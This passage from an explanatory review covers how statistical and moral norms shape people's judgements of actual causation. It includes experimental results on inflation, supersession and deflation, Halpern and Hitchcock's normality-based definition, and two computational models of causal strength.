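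The researchers recruited 480 people for a study of broken rules and another 480 for a study of improbable events. In one scenario from the second study, a professor needs new computers, which two committees can approve. One of the committees almost always says yes in one version and almost never does in the other. The table gives participants' average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the person or event that differed between versions caused the outcome.

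| Study | Structure | Normal | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | both needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Rules | either enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Probabilities | both needed | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Probabilities | either enough | 4.67 | 3.89 |

The reversal appears in both studies. It is smaller than the inflation, particularly for rules, but did not differ significantly between stories. A weakness of the second study is that almost a quarter of its participants failed a comprehension question, and the analysis excludes them. Of the 370 who remained, 204 had read a both-needed story and 166 an either-enough one. So people probably found the either-enough stories harder to follow, and the new effect depends on those stories.

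In *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2019) tested 1,008 people on cases where the outcome needed both agents. Breaking a rule raised an agent's own causal rating more if the other agent had also broken one. Supersession, in which one agent's offence lowers the other's causal rating, was weaker when both had broken a rule. The necessity-sufficiency model had implied both results.

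### Changing the probabilities in steps

All these studies compare two extremes, such as "almost always" and "almost never". Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, also tested the probabilities in between, using a game much like the three-box game. Joe draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar only if he gets green from the left box and blue from the right. The chance of drawing each of these colours ranged from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which makes a hundred combinations. In every combination, Joe draws both colours and wins. The study had 999 participants, who each rated how far the green ball had caused the win in up to five combinations.

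On average, people rated the green ball higher when green was rare (inflation) and lower when blue was rare (supersession), but the ratings did not change evenly. Inflation was much weaker between probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, and the rating dropped sharply when green became certain. On a scale from 0 to 1, a certain green ball received an average rating of 0.27, below the 0.41 to 0.44 expected from the trend across the other probabilities. When blue was certain, green's rating jumped to 0.70, above the expected value of about 0.54.

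People seem to treat a ball that Joe is certain to draw differently from one he is very likely to draw. This fits Cheng and Novick's finding about factors that are always present. When blue was certain but green was not, green alone decided whether Joe won, so it makes sense that green's probability no longer mattered.

People disagreed a good deal more than the average ratings suggest. About 70% of the averages were between 4 and 6 on the original nine-point scale, but only 20% of the individual ratings were. People gave answers all along the scale, so an average of 5 does not mean that most people thought the green ball was half a cause.

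In a second experiment, with 1,013 people, either ball was enough to win. Abnormal deflation appeared again, with green's rating rising almost linearly as drawing green went from rare to certain. Unlike in the earlier studies, the other ball's probability also mattered. People rated green slightly higher when blue was rare, the reverse of supersession. In Alex's game, the coin's rating had also risen when the dice were unlikely to succeed, from 4.27 to 4.46, but only 52 people had rated the versions where either event was enough, too few to detect so small an effect.

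| | The candidate is abnormal | The other event is abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Both events needed | rated higher (abnormal inflation) | rated lower (supersession) |
| Either event enough | rated lower (abnormal deflation) | no change in the earlier studies, slightly higher in Morris and colleagues' |

### When the usual thing is forbidden

Statistical and prescriptive norms produce the same pattern of causal judgements, so Icard and colleagues treat both as contributing to one overall sense of how normal an event is. They leave open how the two kinds of norm combine, which matters when an event is normal by one and abnormal by the other.

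Roxborough and Cumby (2009) changed the pen story again, so that the person who broke the rule was doing what was usual. Assistants may still take pens and professors may not, but in this version professors always take them and assistants never have. A professor and an assistant then each take a pen. Icard and colleagues report that participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not, so the rule influenced their judgements more than the frequencies did.

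The result rules out one simple explanation of the original finding, that people single out rule-breakers only because rule-breaking is rare. It is not enough to conclude that broken rules always matter more than rarity, because the experiment used a single story about one minor rule, and there is no common scale for making a broken rule exactly as abnormal as a rare event.

### Four explanations

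Psychologists and philosophers disagree about why norms have these effects. Mark Alicke argues that people who think someone has behaved badly want to blame that person, and adjust their causal judgement to support the blame they already feel. In support of this view, *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (Henne, O'Neill and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which people's ratings of blame and causation were highly correlated.

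Samland and Waldmann, and Sytsma, Livengood and Rose in *Two types of typicality* (2012), think the explanation involves responsibility. Samland and Waldmann argue that the word "caused" is ambiguous, so someone asked whether the professor caused the problem may think they are being asked whether he is accountable for it. A person who understands the question this way can answer it correctly without any bias.

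Julia Driver appeals to conversational habits. Everybody knows that air contains oxygen, so a speaker explaining a fire doesn't mention it. On this view, the unusual factor is simply the one worth mentioning, and the ordinary concept of a cause can remain purely descriptive.

The last explanation concerns the alternatives that people consider. If Billy should have stayed away, the possibility that he did stay away seems more relevant. When the detector needs two people, it would have stayed silent without Billy, so his arrival seems to have made the difference and Suzy's seems not to have been enough by itself. When the detector needs only one person, it would have gone off without Billy, so his arrival made no difference and Suzy's was enough whatever he did. Inflation, supersession, deflation and the lack of supersession in either-enough cases all follow from this idea. Quillien and Lucas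 hold a related view, in which people imagine alternatives that are both probable and close to what happened.

In their simplest forms, the four explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | A malfunctioning object | A common cause, compared with a rare one | An event, when the other event is abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to blame | no effect | no difference | lower, if the outcome is bad |
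| Question about accountability | no effect | no difference, unless someone has to answer for it | unclear |
| Conversational habit | higher | lower | lower |
| Relevant alternatives | higher if both needed, lower if either enough | lower if both needed, higher if either enough | lower if both needed, unchanged if either enough |

Someone who blames Billy may want to clear Suzy, and so deny that she caused the harm. But this motive requires an outcome that is harmful. Reuter and colleagues, in *The good, the bad, and the timely* (2014), had separated two things that were wrong with the professor's act, that it broke a rule and that it turned out badly. Kominsky and colleagues adapted a story of theirs in which Billy and Suzy log in to a computer at the same moment, which unexpectedly deletes some emails. In one version the emails contained dangerous viruses, so deleting them benefited everybody.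 Suzy's rating still fell from 4.27 to 2.90 when Billy had broken a rule by logging in, which means people gave her less credit for the good outcome when she alone had followed the rules.

Abnormal deflation is even harder for the blame account to explain. A person who sets off a detector against orders is more blameworthy than one who does so with permission, whether it takes one person or several to set it off. If blame drove the ratings, they should rise in both cases, but they fall when one person is enough. The same objection applies to the accountability reading. Icard and colleagues leave open that blame has some influence. Inflation was weaker in their one story with a good outcome, in which the characters start a car, and Alicke and colleagues had found the same thing. People may be reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit for something good, and this could operate alongside whatever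 produces the main pattern.

Experiments with objects once seemed to support the accountability account. When a person uses a tool to do something wrong, the wrongdoing raises the causal rating of the person but not of the tool, as one would expect if people were assigning responsibility. Kominsky and Phillips (2019), in *Immoral professors and malfunctioning tools*, replied that the tool in such cases has not violated any norm. A tool violates a norm when it fails to work as it should. In their fourth experiment, as Henne and colleagues describe it, people acted immorally in some stories and objects malfunctioned in others. Participants responded similarly to both and tended to pick whatever had violated a norm.

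Critics have answered that the wording of a story can make an object sound like an agent. Henne and colleagues therefore replaced the stories with animations that showed nobody who could be blamed. In each of three videos, two balls collide, one rolls towards a goal, and a paddle may or may not move into its path. Before each video, 275 participants learned either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to do what it then did. The video stopped before the ball reached the goal, so there was not yet an outcome to blame anyone for, and participants chose what *would* cause the ball to get there. They chose an event more often if it violated a norm in all three videos, though the effect was several times stronger in two of them than in the third.

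Driver's account easily explains the judgements about objects, since a malfunction is worth mentioning, and it also explains those about the oxygen. It again has trouble with deflation, because an improbable success is at least as newsworthy when something else would have produced the outcome, yet people rated it lower. A subtler account of conversation might solve this problem. Bebb and Beebee argue that these experiments cannot settle the matter, because they measure how far people agree with a sentence, and someone may reject a sentence as misleading without thinking it false.

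Phillips and colleagues tried to test the fourth explanation directly. They took a morally neutral version of the story and asked some participants to write a paragraph about what else the agent could have done, and others to summarise the story. Those who wrote about alternatives judged the agent to be more of a cause, much as if the agent had done something wrong. Sytsma (2023), in *Resituating the Relevance of Alternatives for Attributions*, grants that this looks like compelling evidence, but disputes what it shows. One worry is that participants who describe what a person could have done instead may come to feel that the person should have done it, in which case the experiment would have altered their moral judgement as well.

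Some results don't fit the fourth explanation either. As it stands, it predicts neither the jumps at certainty nor the reverse supersession that Morris and colleagues found. Woodward describes another misfit, from experiments by Gerstenberg and Icard (2020). Balls A and B roll towards a third ball, E, and on the way each may hit a barrier that usually stops it or usually lets it through. When both get through, people pick the ball that usually doesn't as the cause if E needs both pushes, and the ball that usually does if either push is enough. When E needs both pushes and neither ball gets through, either blockage alone would have kept E still, so by analogy people should pick the more usual blockage. Instead, they chose each about half the time.

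Still, only the fourth explanation both predicts that the offender's rating falls when either event alone was enough and extends naturally to dice and paddles. Most of the exceptions involve events that are certain or that failed to happen, so explaining them may require a better account of which alternatives people consider rather than a different kind of theory.

### Whether norms make causation subjective

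If rules about pens affect what caused a shortage of pens, causation may seem to depend on us. As Bebb and Beebee state the problem, if people are right that the plants died because the gardener failed to water them, and not because the Queen failed to, then what causes what depends partly on who had a duty to do what. Causation would then not be a relation that holds in nature regardless of human interests. One could reply that the mental process behind these judgements is faulty, or that people are only choosing what is worth mentioning.

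Woodward accepts neither response, because he denies that there is a single concept of causation for norms to contaminate. There are many causal questions, and selection answers one of them. Someone can ask for a drug's total effect, or for the part of it that occurs through blood pressure. The psychologist Patricia Cheng asks people how probable an effect would become if the cause were introduced where no other causes were present, a question designed so that the answer does not depend on how common the cause is. Coulomb's law gives the same force between two electric charges whether such charges are common or rare. Our interests determine which question we ask, but once the question is specified, it often has an objectively correct answer.

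On this view norms belong in selection because selection serves a practical purpose. Hitchcock and Knobe argued in *Cause and Norm* (2009) that nobody needs the concept of an actual cause to predict events or deliberate rationally, and that the influence of norms is a clue to what the concept is for. Woodward shows how even deflation could be useful. Suppose a patient dies with two diseases, one common and one rare, each fatal on its own. Anyone who wants to prevent further deaths should work on the common disease, and people also select the common event in an either-enough case.

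Woodward credits Cheng with another possible rationale. A doctor who knew the symptoms but not which disease was present would sensibly attribute them to the more common one. Woodward admits that it is a little strange for people to reason this way when the experimenter has told them that both causes were present.

If selecting causes has a purpose, people can do it badly. Malnutrition seldom kills by itself, but it makes many different infections fatal. The particular infection is rarer than the malnutrition, so norms favour naming the infection as the cause of death, and coroners generally do. Treating the malnutrition would protect the patient against all these infections. Woodward thinks there is a good case that malnutrition is the better choice of cause, though he knows of no experiment on what people would say.

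His argument protects the objectivity of Coulomb's law and of drug trials. It protects everyday causal claims less well, because "Smith caused the problem" could answer more than one causal question. Bebb and Beebee point out that a court may need to establish what harm a defendant's negligence caused before it decides whether the defendant is liable. If the negligence has already led jurors to attribute more harm to the defendant, it counts against the defendant twice.

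### Choosing a norm for an automated decision

Software that singles out an input as abnormal needs a norm, which somebody has to choose. A statistical norm requires a comparison group. Bebb and Beebee use an example from metaphysics in which scientists from Venus, where lightning is common and oxygen is scarce, watch a forest burn on Earth. Forest rangers would say the lightning caused the fire, while the scientists from Venus would presumably say the oxygen did.

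The bank's model refused Sara, the loan applicant, because her income and savings were both too low. A little more of either would have been enough for approval, so the refusal depended on both being low. In such cases, abnormal inflation leads people to see the more unusual factor as more of a cause. Savings of 20,000 may be ordinary for a 25-year-old but low for the bank's usual borrowers. Her income might therefore be the cause if she is compared with others her age, and her savings if she is compared with successful applicants. The bank's model does not determine which comparison is right.

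The designer must also decide whether "normal" means usual or permitted. In the firm that Beckers describes, Billy objects to every religious candidate, so a norm based on what usually happens to religious candidates would not single out his objection. A norm based on what the law allows would, but only if the model has a variable for Billy's objection. If the only inputs are the entries on the application form, the closest one is the candidate's religion, and no rule forbids a candidate from having a religion.

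## Adding normality to the formal definition

A definition of cause that uses only a model's equations must treat two cases with matching equations alike. People sometimes judge such cases differently, which Halpern and Hitchcock call the *problem of isomorphism*. Both this problem and the experiments on pens and policies gave them reason to include norms in the definition itself.

One of their pairs begins with the dry forest:

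fire = max(lightning, match).

The other case is the bodyguard's antidote, added to coffee that the assassin had decided not to poison:

survival = max(no poison, antidote).

The two equations are the same, and all four inputs have the value 1. Halpern and Hitchcock build on the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which makes each of the four a cause by itself. Calling the match a cause seems reasonable, but most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. The 2015 version doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it makes every input part of a cause in both.

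### An ordering of possible situations

Halpern and Hitchcock leave the equations alone and add an ordering of *worlds*. A world gives every variable in the model a value, such as lightning, no match and no fire, and it need not obey the equations. They write s ⪰ s′ when world s is at least as normal as world s′. A witness, the alternative situation in which the outcome fails to happen, now has to meet one more condition:

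witness ⪰ what actually happened.

This follows an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that when people imagine an event turning out differently, they tend to change its exceptional features to routine ones, and seldom the reverse. When somebody strikes a match and a fire starts, a world where nobody strikes the match is at least as normal as the actual one, but a world without oxygen is much less normal, so the match counts as a cause and the oxygen does not. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the oxygen would count as a cause too.

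The ordering also ranks the remaining causes. A cause may have several witnesses, and its rank depends on the most normal one, its *best witness*. Halpern and Hitchcock expect people to be more willing to call something a cause the more normal its best witness is relative to those of the other candidates.

The ordering of worlds by normality starts from what is typical for each variable. One world is more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value and none has a less typical value. If each world has a more typical value than the other for some variable, the two are usually *incomparable*, which is different from being equally normal. The ordering is *partial* because it allows incomparable pairs.

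In the forest, lightning and dropped matches are both atypical, so the world with neither is more normal than the actual world. That world is the witness for both causes, so they tie. In the coffee case, poison and antidote are both atypical. The actual world includes an antidote and no poison, while the witness includes poison and no antidote. The two worlds are incomparable, so the witness is not *at least as normal* as the actual world, and the antidote is not a cause. The assassin's restraint has the same witness, so it is not a cause either, though Halpern and Hitchcock don't find this especially counterintuitive.

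Probabilities would make the two worlds comparable, because either one probability is higher or they are equal. Halpern's earlier proposal, whose ranking also compared every pair of worlds, could exclude the antidote as a cause only by assuming that an unnecessary antidote is more normal than a poisoning without one. He and Hitchcock later thought this assumption unnatural. The ordering must also cover broken rules and faulty machines, which may not share a scale with rare events. The equations determine what would have happened if something had been different, and the ordering does not affect this. Halpern and Hitchcock's companion paper, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), describes the causal model as the objective core of causation.

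### Ranking the draws in the three-box game

The only norms in the three-box game are statistical, so for illustration we can measure a world's normality by its probability. The three-ball win has a probability of 0.02375 and the two-ball win 0.00125. A witness must be at least as probable as the win we compare it with. The table lists every witness that the 2005 version accepts before we apply this condition.

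| Round | Witness (low, middle, high) | Probability | Draws it supports as causes | Normal enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-ball win | black, black, coloured | 0.45125 | low, middle | yes |
| Three-ball win | black, coloured, black | 0.02375 | low, high | yes, exactly equal |
| Three-ball win | coloured, black, black | 0.00125 | middle, high | no |
| Two-ball win | black, coloured, black | 0.02375 | low | yes |
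| Two-ball win | coloured, black, black | 0.00125 | middle | yes, exactly equal |

In the three-ball win, the low and middle draws tie for first because they share the best witness, and the high draw ranks below them. In the two-ball win, the low draw ranks first and the middle draw second, while the black ball from the high box has no witness. The 2015 version counts pairs of draws as the causes of the three-ball win, and normality now provides a reason to prefer the low and middle pair to the other two pairs.

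The high draw barely qualifies as a cause. If the low box held two coloured balls instead of one, the three-ball win would be more probable than the high draw's best witness, and the high draw would no longer be a cause. It also doesn't qualify if we judge normality by typical values instead of probabilities. A black ball is typical for the low box and a coloured ball for the high box, so the high draw's best witness is more typical than the actual draw for the low box but less typical for the high box, which makes the two incomparable.

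People agree with the ranking for the two-ball win. Quillien and Lucas report average ratings of 7.65 for the low draw and 6.36 for the middle one, on a scale from 1 to 9. But in the three-ball win, people rated the middle draw highest at 6.52, ahead of the low draw at 5.52 and the high draw at 5.12. A different ordering of worlds would not make the definition match these ratings. Every witness in that round changes two draws, so the two draws changed in the most normal witness would always tie.

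The same limitation affects abnormal deflation, where people rate a forbidden or unlikely event lower because another event would have been enough. When either of two events is enough, both have the same single witness, the world where neither happens. The theory therefore ranks them equally, however abnormal one of them is. It does better when the outcome needed both events. In the motion-detector study, Suzy's witness is the world where she stays away and Billy arrives, which is less normal if Billy has orders to stay away. The theory therefore ranks her arrival lower, which is supersession.

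### Omissions and intervening acts

Halpern and Hitchcock also use the normality ordering to explain why philosophers who agree about all the equations can still disagree about causes. In their example, a homeowner goes on holiday, the weather is hot, a neighbour does not water the flowers, and the flowers die. The witness for the weather as a cause is a cool day without watering, and the witness for the neighbour's failure is a hot day with watering. Four views about whether omissions can be causes correspond to different orderings.

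| View of omissions | Watering, compared with what happened | Cool day, compared with watering |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes | less normal | more normal |
| Always causes | at least as normal | about equally normal |
| Causes of a secondary kind | at least as normal | clearly more normal |
| Causes if someone failed to do what was expected | at least as normal if the neighbour had promised to water | depends on the case |

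The first view relies on a distinction between acting and not acting that isn't always clear. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath has done something or only failed to breathe.

In their legal example, the ranking of two causes changes in a way that lawyers find natural. Anne negligently spills petrol, Bob throws a cigarette into it, and a fire starts. The law treats negligence as worse than carelessness, and malice as worse than either. If Bob was careless, the witness for Anne's negligence still contains his carelessness, while the witness for his carelessness still contains her negligence. The first witness is more normal, so her negligence is the better cause. If Bob acted out of malice, the witness for her negligence contains his malice and is the less normal of the two, so his act becomes the better cause. Under legal doctrine,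 Anne did not cause the fire in this second case. The theory still counts her negligence as a cause but ranks it lower, because a world without it is still more normal than what happened.

### Whether a better model would do instead

In *Cause without Default* (2017), the philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue that a well-chosen model makes defaults and normality orderings unnecessary. The antidote supports them. In a footnote, Halpern and Hitchcock add a variable for whether the antidote actually neutralised any poison:

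neutralised = poison and antidote

survival = no poison or neutralised

The victim's survival depends on the antidote only if we imagine that there was poison. But the 2005 definition then requires the victim to survive even if we return "neutralised" to its actual value, which is no. The victim would die, so the antidote is not a cause. Under the 2015 version, the antidote is again not a cause or part of one. If we hold "neutralised" at no, adding the poison kills the victim, so the assassin's restraint is a cause by itself. Halpern and Hitchcock call this solution arguably preferable to their own, and it also gives the more natural result for the assassin.

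Extra variables don't distinguish the match from the oxygen, because the fire would not have happened without either. Blanchard and Schaffer attribute the influence of norms on such judgements to a general bias in human thinking, which a theory of causation can leave out. That bias would have to be fairly sophisticated to produce abnormal deflation as well as abnormal inflation. A tendency to imagine some alternatives rather than others could produce both. Predicting what people call the cause would then still require norms, even if norms were not part of causation.

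Adding norms brings a risk of choosing the ordering to fit the desired answer. In Halpern and Hitchcock's version of the poison story, a second bodyguard poisons the drink only because the antidote is already in it. If adding poison and adding antidote are both ranked as untypical, the theory wrongly makes the antidote a cause of the survival, because the witness, with poison but no antidote, has one untypical feature and the actual world has two. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore rank the second bodyguard's possible *policies* instead of his acts. Never adding poison is the most typical, adding it only after the antidote is next, and adding it regardless is the least typical. The witness now requires the policy of adding poison regardless, which is less typical than his actual policy, so the antidote is no longer a cause.

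A referee raised a similar problem about a dam that holds during exceptional rain and saves a town. Dams typically hold, so a world in which this one breaks is less normal, and the definition seems to imply that the dam did not save the town. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that what is typical may depend on the rain, in which case breaking would not be atypical in such a storm. Both repairs are reasonable, but they came after the verdict was known. Halpern and Hitchcock reply more generally that people can defend and criticise an ordering on rational grounds, as a lawyer must when arguing about what a defendant caused.

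Someone also has to write the ordering down. This is easy for the eight possible draws in the three-box game. In *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) consider it impractical in large settings with continuous values. In their example, a robot pushes a block across a table in a room full of other objects. Without norms, the position of every object is a cause of the block's movement, since any of them could have been in the way. Excluding the other objects by hand would mean ranking a vast number of possible arrangements of the room.

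### Lauren, Jane and the crashed computer

Halpern and Hitchcock meant their theory to account for people's judgements. In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose ran 17 studies to test whether it does. They also tested the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition, which the theory extends, and Hitchcock's 2007 theory, which gives each variable a default value. They used a case by Joshua Knobe in which Lauren and Jane log in to a company computer that crashes when two people use it at once. Company policy allows Lauren to log in but forbids Jane from doing so.

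Livengood and colleagues argue that all three imply both women caused the crash. On Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, Jane is a cause because it would have been more normal for her to obey the policy. Lauren is also a cause, because she was free to log in but did not have to, so not logging in would have been just as normal for her. The table shows average agreement that each woman caused the crash, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), with 4 as neutral.

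| Version of the story | Participants | Lauren | Jane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy forbids Jane to log in | 72 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| The same, with a system designed for one user | 52 | 2.08 | 5.44 |
| No policy mentioned | 71 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| No policy mentioned, with a system designed for one user | 66 | 3.18 | 3.23 |

The pattern was similar in repeat studies where each person rated only one statement. A defender of Halpern and Hitchcock could explain the first two rows by the ranking, since Jane's best witness is more normal than Lauren's. The last two rows are harder to explain, because people denied that either woman caused the crash. Halpern and Hitchcock expect people to be less willing to call something a cause when another candidate ranks as high, so the tie between the two women might explain the denials. But in the final study, only Lauren logged in and any login would crash the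 computer, yet agreement that she caused the crash was still between 2.36 and 2.96 in all five versions. It made no relevant difference whether such logins were usual or unusual, for her or for employees in general. When a second page added information about permission, agreement rose to between 5.56 and 6.02.

The computer might seem to be the cause, since computers are not supposed to crash when two people log in. When participants could also rate the computer in the version without a policy, their agreement that it caused the crash averaged 6.44. Halpern and Hitchcock could treat the computer's fault as the abnormal event in that version. They could not do so in the version where the system works as designed, yet people also denied that the women caused the crash there.

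Livengood and colleagues propose dropping statistical norms from the theory and counting whatever the rules allow as normal. Lauren's staying away is then less normal than her logging in, so her login has no acceptable witness. This change fits all their versions of the story, but the theory could no longer explain why probabilities affect ratings in games of dice or coloured balls. They reply that the dice study asked whether Alex won "because of" the coin flip, and they found that people agreed more with "because" than with "caused" in the story with only Lauren (4.03 against 2.70). Wording therefore matters, but in Icard and colleagues' study probabilities also changed people's agreement that something had *caused* the outcome, so the effect of probability is not limited to "because". It is safer to conclude that a theory of these judgements needs both statistical norms and rules, and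 that broken rules can matter a great deal where frequencies do not.

### What the norms are for

Even if norms always influenced causal judgements, that would not show that they are part of causation. McDonald distinguishes these two claims in *Norms in Actual Causation* and considers the best reasons for inferring the second from the first. One is that a theory of causation should agree with people's intuitions about cases. But people also have the intuition that causation does not depend on what anyone thinks or says, and a definition that includes moral and social norms conflicts with that intuition. Norms can also conflict with each other, as when an act is common but wrong. Blanchard and Schaffer object that choosing the relevant norm then depends on our interests, which makes causation even less independent of us.

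McDonald proposes an alternative, causal relativism, in which one event causes another only relative to a set of background possibilities. Norms determine which set people have in mind, but the causal relations hold in the world relative to every set. The professor's taking a pen caused the shortage relative to the possibilities in which he might not have taken it and the assistant still took one. The assistant's act also caused the shortage, relative to a set with their roles reversed, but people have little interest in that set. Halpern and Hitchcock could accept most of this. They agree that there is an objective causal structure and that practical concerns influence which causes people select. They say they disagree with the traditional view only about whether "actual cause" belongs to the objective structure or to the selection.

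The other reason is Hitchcock and Knobe's argument that people don't need the concept of an actual cause for prediction, so it must owe its usefulness to norms. McDonald replies that a concept can exist for reasons other than its usefulness. People learn about causes partly from single events, through cues such as one object touching another just before the second one moves, and the concept may have come from learning this way.

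### Whether causation comes in degrees

Halpern and Hitchcock's theory allows one event to be more of a cause than another, which some philosophers think impossible. Carolina Sartorio (2020) compares two shootings in which two assassins fire at once. Either bullet alone would have killed the victim in the first shooting, while both were needed in the second. If an event is more of a cause the closer it comes to being necessary, each bullet contributed more in the second shooting, but if the measure is how close it comes to being sufficient, each contributed more in the first. Sartorio sees no general way to resolve such conflicts and concludes that causation has no degrees. Baron and colleagues (2025) similarly object that there are many possible measures and no reason to prefer one.

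Their opponents include Goh (2020), who criticises David Lewis's account of causation as influence for failing to capture intuitions about which of two events was more of a cause. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, in *Degrees of Token Causality* (2026), use evidence from psychology to reply to Sartorio and to Baron and colleagues. They reject the suggestion that people who give middling ratings are only unsure whether something was a cause. O'Neill and colleagues (2022) asked people about businesses whose dumped waste had contaminated a site. When more businesses were involved, people rated each as less of a cause, but their confidence did not fall, and some were completely confident that a cause was weak. The same studies found that uncertainty can also produce middling ratings. The degrees don't seem to be an artefact of the rating scales either, since similar patterns appear on scales from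 1 to 7 and from 0 to 100.

This is good evidence that people think of causes in degrees, but Illari and colleagues take no position on whether causation itself comes in degrees. They respond to the objection that measures of degree conflict by arguing that degrees can be useful without a unique measure. They think scientists often have too many causes. One map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them but does not show how much each contributes, so it is hard to use to explain why obesity rose in a particular place. They agree with Sartorio, though, that degrees of causation cannot determine how much moral responsibility each person bears.

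## Scoring an input the way people do: imagined alternatives and two models of causal strength

Halpern and Hitchcock rank a cause by its single most normal witness, so their theory treats the low and middle draws in the three-ball win as equal causes, although people rate the middle draw higher. Two models from psychology avoid this tie by scoring each candidate cause across many alternatives. Both assume that people imagine a range of ways things could have gone, but they calculate the score from that range differently.

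### Which alternatives people imagine

One way to imagine how a round of the three-box game could have gone is to replay it from the start, drawing every ball with its actual probability. This ignores what happened in the original round. Another way is to change one draw and keep the rest, as the but-for test does, but this ignores how likely each alternative was. Quillien and Lucas use a rule between these two, which Lucas and Kemp proposed in 2015 to explain how people answer questions such as "If Alice had drawn a black ball, would she have lost?"

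For each input, the rule keeps the actual value with probability s and otherwise draws a new value from the input's real probabilities. The *sampling propensity* of a value x is the probability that it turns up in an imagined alternative:

SP(X = x) = s × δ(x) + (1 − s) × Pr(x).

Here Pr(x) is the real probability of x, and δ(x) is 1 if x is what actually happened and 0 otherwise. The *stability parameter* s measures how closely the imagined alternatives match the actual event. If s is 0, people imagine the round replayed from scratch. If s is 1, every alternative is a copy of what happened, so people have nothing to compare it with.

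Quillien and Lucas's preferred model fit best with s = 0.73. At that value, the low box yields a coloured ball in 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.05 = 0.7435 of the imagined versions of the three-ball win, compared with 0.05 of real rounds. About 63% of the imagined rounds repeat the actual one exactly. In the two-ball win, the high box gave a black ball, so it yields a coloured one in only 0.27 × 0.95 = 0.2565 of the imagined rounds.

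Lucas and Kemp's formula also has a theoretical justification. It follows from assuming that someone mentally rewinds the world to an earlier moment and lets it run forward again, and that at each instant every input has a small chance of leaving its actual path.

The formula has no term for moral or legal rules. Icard and colleagues assume that sampling propensity depends on both senses of normality, because people asked for an alternative tend to mention good possibilities as well as frequent ones. Neither team claims to have shown that people draw samples in their heads. Sampling is a convenient way to describe the calculation, and the mind may reach the same answer in another way.

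### Two scores for the same alternatives

Icard and colleagues' *necessity-sufficiency model* begins by drawing a value for the candidate cause C. If C is absent in the imagined situation, the next step is to check whether the outcome E would have failed to happen without C, with everything else as it actually was. If C is present, the next step is to let the other inputs vary and check whether C brings about E anyway. The score is the share of checks that succeed:

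K = (1 − SP(C)) × necessity + SP(C) × sufficiency.

Necessity is 1 if C passes the but-for test and 0 if it does not. Icard and colleagues leave the exact definition of sufficiency open. Quillien and Lucas use one of their suggestions, the probability that adding C would produce E in an imagined situation where neither happens. In the model, a rare candidate's score depends mainly on whether it was necessary, and a common candidate's score depends mainly on whether it was sufficient.

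The two checks are designed to treat the circumstances differently. A spark can be necessary for a fire because of some chance event that day, and people don't discount it as a cause for that reason. They are more demanding about sufficiency, and want a cause that would have produced the outcome even if the circumstances had been somewhat different.

Quillien, in *When do we think that X caused Y?* (2020), starts instead from the way scientists report experiments. An effect size states how much an outcome changes, in standard deviations, when a cause changes by one standard deviation. The *counterfactual effect size model* computes one for a single event, in four steps:

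1. Imagine many ways the event could have gone.
2. For each, make a twin by setting C to a new, randomly drawn value and working out E again.
3. Divide the change in E by the change in C.
4. Average the results and multiply by the standard deviation of C divided by that of E.

The last step makes the units irrelevant, so a temperature gets the same score whether it is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It also lowers the score of anything that hardly varies across the alternatives, such as the oxygen in a forest.

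If E doesn't affect C and nothing else affects both, the score equals the correlation between C and E across the imagined situations. For events that either happen or don't, O'Neill, Quillien and Henne (2022), in *A Counterfactual Model of Causal Judgments in Double Prevention*, write it as

κ = √[P(C)(1 − P(C)) / (P(E)(1 − P(E)))] × [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)].

The second bracket is the difference C makes to the chance of the outcome. The square root compares how much C varies with how much E varies. Quillien's original version drew alternatives according to their real probabilities, which is the same as setting s to 0. He and Lucas later added the pull towards what actually happened.

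### Why a rare cause gains in one case and loses in the other

The simplest cases have two events. For example, a motion detector might need two people to set it off, or only one. Let c be the sampling propensity of the candidate and a that of the other event, and suppose both happened. The table gives each model's formula and its scores for a rare and a common candidate when a is 0.5.

| Structure | Model | Score | c = 0.1 | c = 0.9 |
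|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | necessity-sufficiency | 1 − c(1 − a) | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Both needed | effect size | √[a(1 − c) / (1 − ac)] | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Either enough | necessity-sufficiency | c | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Either enough | effect size | √[c(1 − a) / (a + c − ac)] | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Both models produce abnormal inflation when the outcome needs both events and abnormal deflation when either is enough, but for different reasons. In the necessity-sufficiency model, when the outcome needs both events, a candidate has a necessity of 1 but a sufficiency of *a*, because it works only if the other event also occurs. The rarer the candidate, the more its score depends on necessity, so rare candidates score higher. When either event is enough, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so common candidates score higher.

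In the effect size model, if an outcome needs two events and people usually imagine the more common one happening, the outcome occurs almost exactly when the rarer one does. When either event is enough, the rarer one seldom makes a difference, and the outcome matches the common one more closely.

Both models also predict supersession, since their scores rise with a when both events are needed. They differ on the other event's effect when either event is enough. The necessity-sufficiency score is then c, whatever a is. The effect size score falls as a rises, which is the reverse supersession that Morris and colleagues found in their game with green and blue balls.

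The effect size model also produces something like the jumps at certainty in the same experiment. With blue at 0.5 and s at 0, green's score falls from 0.41 to 0.30 as green's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and to 0 when green is certain. If blue is certain, green's score is 1 whatever green's probability. People's ratings moved in the same directions, but by much less.

Quillien compared the models on these data. A version of his model that scaled each ball's score against the other's fit best when Joe needed both colours, but did no better than the necessity-sufficiency model when either colour was enough. He also cautions that the reverse supersession was weak and came mostly from cases where blue was certain.

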